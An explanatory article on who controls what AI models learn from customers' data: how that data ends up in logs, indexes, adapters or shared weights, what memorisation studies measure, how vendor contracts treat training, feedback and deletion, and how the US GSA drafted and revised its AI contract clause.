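# Who owns what an AI model learns from a customer's data and use

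## What does a model keep from the people and organisations that use it?

An AI model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants consists of a very large set of numbers called weights and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. The company that trains the model is its developer. The company that sells access to a system built on the model is the vendor. Some developers sell their own models, and many software firms sell products that run on someone else's. An organisation that uses the system in its business is the deployer, or the customer when discussing contracts, and the person who uses the system directly is the end user. Customers and end users supply documents, prompts, corrections and usage records. Vendors store some of this and train on some of it. It is hard to say who owns the result, in good part for technical reasons. A single repair manual, for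 example, can end up in half a dozen forms, and a right that makes sense for one form can be meaningless for another.

In a case adapted from *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), a post on technology law, a manufacturer gives a vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records and repair notes, and the vendor strips out names and serial numbers before using them. This may settle most of the privacy concerns, but it does little to protect the manufacturer's competitive position. Brown points out that a rival would gain almost nothing from learning that one machine broke down one Tuesday afternoon, but a great deal from learning which mix of vibration, temperature and maintenance history comes three weeks before a breakdown. No single record contains that pattern, but training picks it up from the relations among thousands of records.

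### How the records get in

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, obtains a probability for every possible next token, and compares these with the token that follows. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the right token more probable, and moves the weight a little in that direction. No step in this procedure saves a record of the text. Training on one repair note changes a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and training on the next note changes the same weights again.

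Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model, called the base model, using a smaller, chosen set of data. The resulting differences in the weights are the learned changes. But a vendor can also make good use of the manufacturer's records without training on them, so there are six places to look.

| Place | What sits there | Can anyone point to it? | Copy it out? | Delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
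| Raw files | The records as the manufacturer sent them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone also clears the backups |
| Interaction logs | Prompts, answers, tool use, ratings and corrections | Yes, if the vendor labels entries by customer | Yes | Yes |
| Search index or memory store | Passages and notes that the system looks up when it answers | Yes | Yes, though another vendor's software may not read it | Yes |
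| Adapter | A small, separate set of weights trained on the records | Yes, it is a file | Yes, but it needs its base model | Yes |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | A complete model with all its weights adjusted | Yes, as a whole model | Only along with the developer's model | Yes, as a whole model |
| Shared model | One set of weights that serves many customers | No | No | Not by erasing a file |

Logs are often the best training material a vendor gets from its customers. When a technician corrects the system by saying that a fault was in the pump shaft, not the seal, the vendor gets a single log entry containing the question, the wrong answer and the right one.

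Unlike training, a search index leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vendor cuts the repair notes into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a technician asks about a noisy bearing, the software finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt. Once the vendor removes a passage, the next answer cannot draw on it. But the index holds more than the manufacturer handed over. Brown (2026), in *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet*, calls embeddings, retrieval indexes, classifications and similar material the "customer-specific knowledge layer". A vendor can return all the original files and still keep that layer. Whether it counts as the customer's data depends largely on how the contract defines the term.

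### Adapters, and why they need their base

Most adapters follow the recipe of Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021). A model stores its weights in rectangular grids, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. Low-rank adaptation leaves W untouched and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Multiplied together they form a grid of the same size as W, and the system runs on the sum:

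W′ = W + BA

The adapter is small because the rank, r, is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights, so the adapter for that matrix has 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original number. GPT-3, a 2020 model, took up 350 gigabytes, and Hu and colleagues cut the part they had to store for each task to 35 megabytes. One copy of the model and a hundred adapters therefore need about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

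Vendors use this method because it costs less. It also benefits the manufacturer, because everything training drew from its records is in one small, separate file, which the vendor can remove to restore the old model. But to make the model run faster, a vendor may add the file's weights, BA, to the original weights, W, and store only the sum. Subtracting BA restores W, as Hu and colleagues note, but only someone who still has BA can do this.

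The adapter file is useless without the base model it was trained on. For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, where W is the base model's weights and BAx is the adapter's correction. Without the base model, only the correction remains. Suppose one weight in W is 0.70 and fine-tuning found that 0.73 worked better, so the adapter adds 0.03. In a different model, the weight in that position might be −0.20 and have an unrelated function, and adding 0.03 to it would give a value that no training selected.

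*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to adapters when the base model changes. Its adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, had 17.4 million weights and took up 35 megabytes. It could not load on the next generation, Qwen3.5-2B, because the new model had 24 layers instead of 28, most of its attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another) were of a different type, and its vocabulary had grown from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. The paper also tested a refresh of a larger Qwen model, which had the same architecture but newly trained weights. The old adapters loaded, but in a test in which 19 users' adapters tagged films, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. This may be worse than failing to load, because there is no error message.

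How much of an adapter's benefit survives further training of its base model seems to depend more on the training data than on the length of training. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, and put an old adapter on each successive version. Each version did worse with the adapter than the original base did, but better than it did without one. Of these versions, the last did best with the adapter despite having had the most further training, perhaps because news resembles the text the model first learned from. Moving to an unrelated model usually means retraining or discarding the adapter, which *Cross-LoRA* (2025) tries to avoid by converting adapters mathematically.

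Because of this dependence, customers can lose the use of a model they tuned when the provider stops supporting it. In its guide for app makers, *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple says an adapter for its on-device model takes up about 160 megabytes and tells them to train a new one for each version of its toolkit. When a developer asked about a toolkit for the 2026 operating systems in a forum thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters on those systems. App makers still have their adapter files. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with their base models, and it will shut down the bases GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Eight days earlier, it will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, even from active customers. A manufacturer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would by then have lost the usual way to make another, and would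 keep its model only if OpenAI agreed to run the old base on dedicated capacity, which it offers in some cases.

### Whole copies and shared models

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and yields a model as large as the original. The manufacturer's contribution is the difference between the new weights and the old, but it is spread across the whole model, and only someone who holds both versions can calculate it. Handing over the fine-tuned model also means handing over the developer's base model, so a developer that keeps its weights secret has good reason to refuse.

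Even the subtraction doesn't help with a shared model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an unusually frank account of how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the model, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, recalculates all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. This takes about five hours. In a comparison of versions, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

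Each update to the model's weights combines the reactions of many users. Comparing the model before and after an update shows what they changed together, but nobody can tell from that comparison what one firm's programmers contributed. Whether a vendor can later remove one customer's contribution is a separate research problem.

If the manufacturer's records go into a model like this, a competitor that rents the same system may start to get better diagnoses without ever seeing a document. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and observes that many contractual safeguards control who possesses, discloses and retains information, so they hardly apply when a system has only learned from it. The manufacturer can insist that the vendor delete the source files, and the vendor can delete them all without changing the shared model.

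### Memorised records and general skill

A model's weights sometimes keep the record itself, but more often they keep something like a skill. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *How much do language models memorize?* with a training example that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100, a 31-digit number. A model that outputs the right digits may have stored them or may have calculated them. Morris and colleagues therefore count as memorisation only the information a model holds about a particular text beyond what a good general model of such texts would provide, and they count the rest as generalisation.

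To find out how much a model can store, researchers trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, the models memorised until they were full, then increasingly replaced specific details with reusable patterns. If adapters have the same capacity per weight, which is a guess, the 35-megabyte adapter described above could hold about 7.8 megabytes of specific details. That is a few thousand pages of plain text, which is enough to matter to a manufacturer.

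Measured rates of word-for-word retention vary widely with the training data and the size of the model. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million short sequences in a single pass through the data. They then supplied the first 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether the model produced the next 50 exactly, excluding anything the base model could already reproduce. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the rate was 0.015% on general web text and 4.6% on the internal emails of Enron, the failed energy company. Repetition explains much of the gap, because company email is full of templates, disclaimers and forwarded text. Across one family of models, doubling the number of weights also raised the rate by roughly 30% to 80%, depending on the data.

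Models tend to reproduce more of their training data when the dataset is small and they are trained on it repeatedly. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025) fine-tuned models on at most 5,000 examples, for up to eight passes, and counted an example as reproduced if only 20 tokens matched. The share reproduced ranged from 12%, for a model with 2.8 billion weights, to 26%, for one with 70 billion. A manufacturer that has a model fine-tuned on its own repair notes is probably closer to this set-up than to a single pass over a million sequences.

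Studies disagree about how much training data adapters memorise. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned small GPT-2 models on scientific papers, repeating each paper up to 20 times. At the highest repetition, more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's output paraphrased the training data, compared with almost none of the adapter's. This is only partly reassuring, because they generated text from a blank start and didn't give the model part of a real record to continue. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a rank-8 adapter on a model of about a billion weights reproduced 17 distinct personal details when the testers took only the likeliest output, and 165 when they sampled 32 times. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation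 in adapters after 20 passes over the training data, but also that joining the training examples end to end greatly reduced it. A customer who knows only that a model uses an adapter therefore can't tell much about what it retains, and would need to know how it was trained.

All these figures are also lower bounds, because extraction can recover only what a model has memorised and misses some of that. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that tests which take only the most likely next token, as the two largest measurements here did, miss a great deal. In the manufacturer's case, the text most likely to be reproduced word for word is text that recurs, such as the standard wording on a repair form. The rule about vibration and temperature may not appear in any document, so a model could apply it every day without a memorisation test detecting it.

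### Five powers in place of ownership

Brown argues that asking who "owns the data" becomes less useful as value shifts from individual records to what a system learns from them. It helps to break ownership into the things an owner can normally do. For the manufacturer, these are using what the system learned from its records, excluding others from using it, moving it to another vendor in working form, deleting it, and inspecting it. Inspecting it means seeing what the vendor trained on, which version of the model was running and what it produced.

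Someone who owns a lathe has all five at once and rarely thinks about them separately. With learned changes, a customer can have some without the others. The manufacturer may be the only firm allowed to use its adapter, and may have the right to have it erased, but still be unable to use it elsewhere because the base model stays with the vendor. In a shared model, the manufacturer can use what the model learned from it, but so can every competitor that subscribes.

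Inspection is the easiest to forget during a negotiation, since it is of no use until something breaks. Suppose the system reports to a technician that a pump is sound, and a week later the pump bursts. To find out why, an investigator needs the logged exchange, the passages retrieved from the index, the exact weights in use that day and some account of their training. If the manufacturer has switched vendors in the meantime and had everything deleted when it left, as a careful lawyer might well advise, it has destroyed most of that evidence.

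## What do the vendors' standard contracts say?

For most customers, a contract that the vendor wrote determines whether they can use, withhold, move, delete or inspect what a model has learned. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, mainly sell access to models without giving customers a copy. Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning as a service and lets customers take some of the results with them, so its terms cover questions that the other two companies' terms leave open.

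OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab all promise businesses that they won't train on customer content by default. Under the 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement, the customer owns its inputs and outputs, and OpenAI will not use either to develop or improve its services without explicit consent. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer also owns its inputs and outputs, and Anthropic may not train on them, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, a contract for schools, has nearly the same wording. Anthropic's ban was narrower in its commercial terms of January 2024, when it covered only paid services and left out free trials. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can waive the ban by switching on "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic train on whatever the customer submits. Thinking Machines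 Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) rules out training on customers' prompts, outputs and datasets.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customer keeps them | Customer keeps them | Company claims no ownership |
| Outputs | Customer owns them | Customer owns them | Company claims no ownership |
| Training on customer content | Only with explicit consent | Only if the customer opts in | No |
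| Fine-tuned model | No clause on ownership | No clause on ownership | Company keeps its own base model but does not claim the customer's changes |
| Download of weights | No right to it | No right to it | Yes for listed open models; for the company's own, only if it agrees in writing |
| Ratings and feedback | OpenAI may exploit them without restriction | Anthropic may use them without obligation (school terms) | Customer assigns all rights in them |
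| Retention during the contract | No period in the agreement | At least 30 days by default for the most capable models | As long as the service or the law requires |
| Deletion at the end | Within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive content | On request, except for backups and legal duties (school terms) | 30 days to export, after which the company may delete; it must delete or return personal data if the customer so directs |

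Many businesses use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which adds a second contract. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the cloud company runs the service, and Anthropic ordinarily has no access to the customer's inputs or outputs. A company that had no part in training the model may therefore hold the logs, and a customer that wants them after a failure has to know which company to ask.

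### Owning a model and being the only one to use it

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example uploads its repair notes and has an OpenAI model fine-tuned on them. It owns the notes and will own the model's answers, but the agreement has no clause on who owns the fine-tuned model itself. The manufacturer's lawyer could argue that the model is an output, since OpenAI defines output as what its services produce from the customer's input. But the agreement treats fine-tuning as a way to customise models that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI reserves all rights in its services, so OpenAI probably keeps the model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, don't settle the question. They mention fine-tuning files only in an exception to OpenAI's protection against infringement claims, which doesn't cover customers who had no right to use the files. Anthropic classes the files as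 customer content but also doesn't specify who owns the resulting model.

The manufacturer does seem to have exclusive use. OpenAI may use customer content only to serve that customer, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Renting out a model trained on the notes would fit none of these purposes. OpenAI's version of the contract for US federal buyers, approved in April 2026, explicitly bars OpenAI from training any model on an agency's content, except for fine-tuning and similar work "solely for the benefit and use of Customer".

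Exclusive use lets the manufacturer keep rivals from using the model, but not copy it, pledge it to a bank or run it after OpenAI shuts down the base model. If the manufacturer sells one factory, it can't transfer the model with it, because it may transfer the contract only to a buyer of substantially all of its business or assets. It may also be unable to make OpenAI delete the model. OpenAI must delete "Customer Content" within 30 days of the contract's end, but that term covers inputs and outputs, and a fine-tuned model may be neither.

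When a customer fine-tunes one of Thinking Machines' own models, the company keeps the base model and "does not claim ownership in any incremental changes". This gives the customer less than it seems to, because the company only declines to make a claim, whereas OpenAI's agreement expressly transfers whatever rights OpenAI has in outputs. The right to download also does not extend to Thinking Machines' own models, so the manufacturer could own an adapter but be unable to copy it or run the base model it needs.

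If the manufacturer uses one of the listed open models, it can download the weights, including its own changes, and run them on its own machines, subject to the model developer's licence. It has 30 days after the contract ends to download them, unless the company ended the contract because of a breach, in which case it loses that period. The choice of base model, which engineers usually make based on quality and price, therefore affects what the manufacturer can keep more than the ownership clause does.

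### Consumer accounts

A technician who pastes repair notes into a personal Claude account does so under a different contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out training on non-public chats, with exceptions for feedback and for chats flagged for a safety review. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a new policy. Users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had until 8 October to choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

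Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic presented this change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for the tracking project Open Terms Archive, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description fits the contract better.

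Anthropic also keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if the user refuses. The new rules apply to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training, but the promise does not cover models it has already trained.

Both of the 2024 exceptions still apply when a user opts out of training. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the related conversation as part of the feedback, may train on it, and keeps it for five years. A technician who has refused training, pastes in ten pages of repair notes and then clicks thumbs down on the answer has probably allowed Anthropic to store the notes and train on them. The safety exception is also broader now. In 2024 Anthropic could use flagged chats to get better at enforcing its usage policy, including by training models for its trust and safety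 team. The 2025 terms also permit safety research and no longer mention that team's models.

This change did not apply to Anthropic's business terms. For the manufacturer, which of the two contracts applies depends mostly on which account its staff use. Anthropic may link an employee's account to the employer's enterprise account if the employee signed up with a work email address, but an account under a private address stays separate.

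Company data can also fall under consumer terms through an app the company builds. Under OpenAI's terms for businesses that build ChatGPT apps, anything an app sends back into a conversation is covered by OpenAI's contract with the user, which may allow OpenAI to use it to improve its services. If the manufacturer built an app for dealers to look up faults, each dealer's account type and settings could determine whether OpenAI may train on the app's answers.

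### What a no-training promise leaves out

A vendor's promise not to train on customer content covers only what the contract defines as customer content. The most valuable material outside that definition is feedback. If a technician types into the chat that the fault was in the pump shaft, the correction is an input, and OpenAI may not use it to improve anything. But if the technician submits the same words through a feedback form, OpenAI may exploit them "without restriction or compensation". Under Anthropic's consumer terms, a rating includes the surrounding conversation. OpenAI's agreement defines feedback only as feedback "regarding the Services" and does not specify whether a rating includes the conversation, so a business customer should have that settled in writing.

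Thinking Machines goes further and takes ownership of feedback, including any know-how in it. In principle, if a customer explained in a suggestion how it prepares its sensor data, it would need Thinking Machines' permission to use its own explanation, though Thinking Machines seems unlikely to enforce this.

Usage data is another gap in customers' protection. Thinking Machines defines it as diagnostic, technical, usage or similar information other than customer content, owns all of it, and may use it to develop new products. The definition probably covers which base models customers choose, how large their training runs are and which settings they end up with. From enough of these records, a vendor could learn how to fine-tune a model for pump makers without reading any of their repair notes. OpenAI's business agreement has no clause on usage data. Its promise covers only inputs and outputs,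 so customers can't tell from the agreement what OpenAI may do with other data.

Clauses on aggregated or de-identified data can undo a promise made elsewhere in the same contract. In its main terms, Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customer content to improve its technology. The attached data processing agreement lets it anonymise the personal data in that content and then process it "for its own purposes", and this agreement takes precedence on the subjects it covers. Read literally, the company may not use a vibration log with no names in it to improve its technology, but it may remove the technician's name from a repair note and use the rest, which is the part a rival would want. A customer would argue that the no-training promise should prevail because it is more specific, and might well win.

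OpenAI promises not to use customer content to "develop or improve" its services, while Anthropic promises not to train models on it. Anthropic's promise is narrower, because a vendor can improve a product without training a model, for instance by turning customers' failed conversations into test questions. The confidentiality clause in Anthropic's terms for schools rules out most such uses, because it lets the company use confidential information, which includes customer content, only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the contract.

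Where a vendor reserves a right to use content to "improve the services", the customer should assume that this includes training. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms are good evidence of this. They allowed the company to use chats to improve its services and develop other products, so it needed a separate sentence to exclude training. The 2025 terms removed that sentence, kept the words about improvement, and added training as an example.

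Some of a vendor's rights outlast the contract. OpenAI's agreement lists the section containing the feedback licence among those that survive termination, but not the sections containing the no-training promise and the duty of confidentiality. The risk to customers is limited because OpenAI must delete their content within 30 days, and the clause denying OpenAI any intellectual property rights in that content survives. But OpenAI may keep content that broke its rules, and a customer with trade secrets has reason to ask that the duty of confidentiality survive too. In the federal version of the agreement, OpenAI added confidentiality to the sections that survive.

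OpenAI's service terms favour the company even more when users share GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT they have customised with their own instructions and uploaded files. Anyone who shares a GPT grants OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, copy, modify and distribute its contents. The clause has no exception for sharing with colleagues, and it does not mention training. If it conflicts with the business agreement, the service terms prevail. The manufacturer would do well to keep its repair handbook out of shared GPTs until OpenAI confirms in writing how the clause and the business agreement apply together.

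### When the vendor changes the terms

Even if a customer has closed all these gaps, the vendor can later change its terms. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that it considers material, and a customer accepts them by continuing to use the service. Changes to Anthropic's school terms take effect 30 days after posting and do not apply retroactively. Thinking Machines' changes take effect on posting unless it sets a later date, and it only has to make a reasonable effort to notify customers of material ones.

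A signed order form protects a customer more than a standard agreement accepted online. OpenAI's updates do not apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice, except for legally required changes and new features, whose terms apply from first use. The order form also prevails over OpenAI's other documents if they conflict, so it is the natural place to say who may use, copy and delete a fine-tuned model. US federal agencies have a stronger position, since material changes need both parties' signatures.

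A dispute arose in 2026 when Anthropic changed how long it keeps business prompts, a term that large customers depend on. Some businesses had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored neither prompts nor outputs. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage for that class of model. Under its service terms, this rule overrides earlier retention commitments. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and a system that discards each request at once can't connect them.

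*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers in regulated industries objected to the retention requirement and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement designed with more than 100 of these customers. The logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them for misuse and sends alerts to the customer. Eligible customers could have zero retention until the system was ready, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw this option.

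The dispute was about storage. Anthropic denied wanting the data for training and said it had never trained on business data without explicit permission. The customers who won the concession included some of the largest banks in the United States, and a mid-sized manufacturer could not have obtained it alone. The new arrangement should also help customers investigate failures, because a customer with its own copy of the logs can read them without the vendor's help.

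### What customers may not learn from the vendor

The contracts also restrict customers from training their own models on a vendor's outputs. Vendors worry that a competitor will collect a strong model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI therefore bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, even though customers own those outputs. Customers may use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. They may also use them to build models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute or sell those models.

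For the manufacturer, a model that sorts vibration readings into types of fault is safe as long as it stays in-house. A repair assistant that answers technicians' questions is riskier because it might count as a competitor of ChatGPT, and the agreement does not define competition. The ban could therefore apply to a customer that wants to leave OpenAI and train a replacement on its old logs. But the ban covers only outputs, so the manufacturer could delete the model's answers from the logs and train on its technicians' questions and corrections, which are inputs. It could also point out that the list of clauses that survive termination does not include the ban.

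Anthropic's school terms prohibit anyone from accessing the service to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Because this ban depends on the customer's purpose, removing the answers from the logs would be a weaker defence under these terms. Thinking Machines also has a broad ban, which is awkward because its customers come to train models. They may not use the service to develop competing products, to benchmark it or "otherwise to our detriment", and the company decides at its own discretion whether they have done so.

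The customer has more trouble enforcing its side. OpenAI's total liability is normally limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the manufacturer paid $200,000 in that period and OpenAI carelessly let the manufacturer's repair notes into a shared model, the manufacturer could recover at most $200,000, however much the advantage it lost over its rivals was worth. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate training in breach of the promise. The same cap and exceptions apply to what OpenAI can recover from a customer that trains a competing model.

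The manufacturer would have to discover the breach before it could claim anything. OpenAI provides independent audit reports once a year on request, but they cover its security controls. Disputes go to arbitration, and at Thinking Machines the proceedings are confidential. Public rulings on these clauses are therefore likely to be rare, and much of the interpretation above is untested.

### Four positions in a negotiation

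Vendors usually start by proposing to keep everything the system learns, though a customer with enough leverage can ask for better terms. There is a good case for the vendor's position when the model is shared, because nobody can separate one customer's contribution from another's, the vendor pays for the training, and every customer benefits from the others' corrections. A small repair shop with a few hundred records would probably gain from this arrangement, but a manufacturer with twenty years of records would be helping to train a model that its competitors also use.

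The manufacturer may therefore demand ownership of everything its data produced. It paid for the breakdowns from which the system learned, and its technicians have more reason to correct mistakes carefully if rivals don't benefit. A vendor gives up little by agreeing to this for an adapter. It would be unworkable for a shared model, because thousands of customers would each own an unidentifiable part of one set of weights, and none could use its part without the rest. Even owning an adapter file is of little use to a customer without access to the base model.

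A lasting licence avoids the argument over who owns the fine-tuned model, because the vendor keeps ownership and the customer may go on using the model after the contract ends. This is closer to what most customers need, but they can't use that right unless someone runs the model. The contract therefore has to require the vendor either to hand over the weights or to keep the old base model running at a stated price for a stated number of years. Vendors have reasonable objections to both. Handing over the weights exposes their most valuable asset, and an old model takes up hardware and may have security flaws that newer models don't.

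The remaining option is a separate copy for each customer, usually an adapter. This design keeps what the model learns from one customer out of competitors' systems, and deleting it only requires erasing a file. Storage is cheap, but the customer gives up the benefit of other customers' corrections and has to pay for retraining whenever the base model changes.

The manufacturer can combine these positions. It would do best with a separate adapter on an open base model, a right to download both, and a licence that lasts as long as it wants to run them. If it needs a model whose weights the developer keeps secret, it should negotiate harder over the hosting period and the right to deletion than over ownership. In either case, it also has to narrow the clauses on feedback and usage data, because a separate adapter does not stop the vendor from training its shared model on the technicians' ratings.

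## What happens when the customer can dictate the terms?

The US government can write its own contract terms, whereas a mid-sized manufacturer has little hope of changing a vendor's standard agreement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026 and a redraft in June. The final text took effect on 19 October. Sellers argued with the agency in public throughout, so the three versions show what a very large customer asks for and what it gives up.

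The final text is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately and also change existing contracts.

### The March draft

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gives the government ownership of all "Government Data". This covers whatever the government submits to the system and whatever the system produces for it, including logs, metadata, corrections, synthetic data and anonymised data. A vendor therefore can't strip the names from a document and keep the rest, which Thinking Machines' data processing agreement arguably allows. Technical data such as token counts and processing times is excluded only if it contains no government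 data and no "government usage context", a phrase the draft did not define.

The government also owns every "Custom Development", meaning any change or configuration that the vendor makes specifically for the government. The definition expressly includes changes to a model from training or fine-tuning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts have no clause on such changes. The vendor keeps the base model. This division is clear for an adapter, but with a fully fine-tuned copy, the government has exclusive use of a model that is mostly the vendor's property.

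The ban on training is wider than the promises in the standard contracts. A vendor may not use Government Data to train, fine-tune or "otherwise" improve a model, or to improve its product for other customers, so it can't turn an agency's failed conversations into test questions. It also may not use the data to inform its strategy, operations or other business decisions. Read literally, that rule would stop a vendor from deciding to build a tool for leases because it noticed agencies asking mostly about them, which seems impossible to enforce.

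When the contract ends, the vendor must delete all Government Data and Custom Developments, along with every copy, backup and derivative, and certify the deletion in writing, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The vendor must also supply tools for exporting the data in open, machine-readable formats, with enough of its structure for another system to rebuild it.

These rights don't guarantee the government a working model after the contract ends. Its licence to use the vendor's AI system ends with the contract. The government then still owns the adapter but has no right to run it on the vendor's base model, and the vendor must erase the adapter unless someone has objected. The draft also requires open formats for Custom Developments, but those don't supply the base model. An agency that wanted a working model afterwards would have to negotiate for an open base model or continued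 hosting, just as the manufacturer would.

According to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, GSA had tried for about a decade to match commercial software terms where the law allowed, and the March draft broke with that practice. The draft did let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the sections on ownership, deletion and export when placing an order, so a vendor with a product that an agency badly wanted could still bargain.

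### What the sellers objected to and what GSA changed

The March draft met heavy resistance, and GSA rewrote much of it. GSA published the redraft in June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. It received more than 75 comments, including some from trade bodies: the Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents makers of enterprise software; the Association for Competitive Technology (2026); and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government.

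| | March draft | June redraft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The government buys AI capabilities | A language model will process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| The vendor's own material | Custom Development excludes earlier and independent work | A new category, Background Data, protects material that existed before the contract | Background Data also includes material developed independently of the contract |
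| Answers that draw on that material | Government owns them | Government owns them, whatever they draw on | Outputs exclude the underlying material |
| Government usage context | No definition | No definition | Defined |
| Other companies with duties | The contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |

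The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) concentrated on ownership. Suppose a vendor's system answers questions by retrieving passages from a guide to pump faults that the vendor wrote. Under the June text, the government would own such an answer "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data". The Coalition described a "circular dynamic" in which the vendor's material goes into the system, comes out in an answer and then belongs to the government. This overstates the danger a little, since owning one answer doesn't mean owning the guide, but an agency that asked enough questions could end up with most of the guide in its answers.

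GSA accepted much of this. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the new definitions. Outputs no longer include "underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary data", and Background Data now covers what a vendor develops independently after the contract begins, which the Coalition had said was missing. The Coalition had also wanted vendors to keep telemetry, security logs, usage metrics and any "model know-how" reflected in outputs. GSA only partly agreed. It excluded "technical system-level generated information" from outputs and defined the usage context it meant to protect.

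Another dispute concerned companies that never signed the contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June redraft passed duties down the whole supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. This makes little sense for a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, because it may not know that a contractor is using its model and it never receives the government's data. The Association for Competitive Technology raised this problem, and PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, called the duties on such developers unworkable. Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

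The final text largely adopts Nvidia's principle. A supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles Government Data in connection with the contract. The main contractor remains responsible for compliance and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. The Coalition had asked for more lenient terms than these, with a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts" wherever a contractor depends on a model provider and a safe harbour if the provider refuses to cooperate. It argued that most contractors build on models that other companies own, and can't force those companies to change their terms or disclose how they configured a model.

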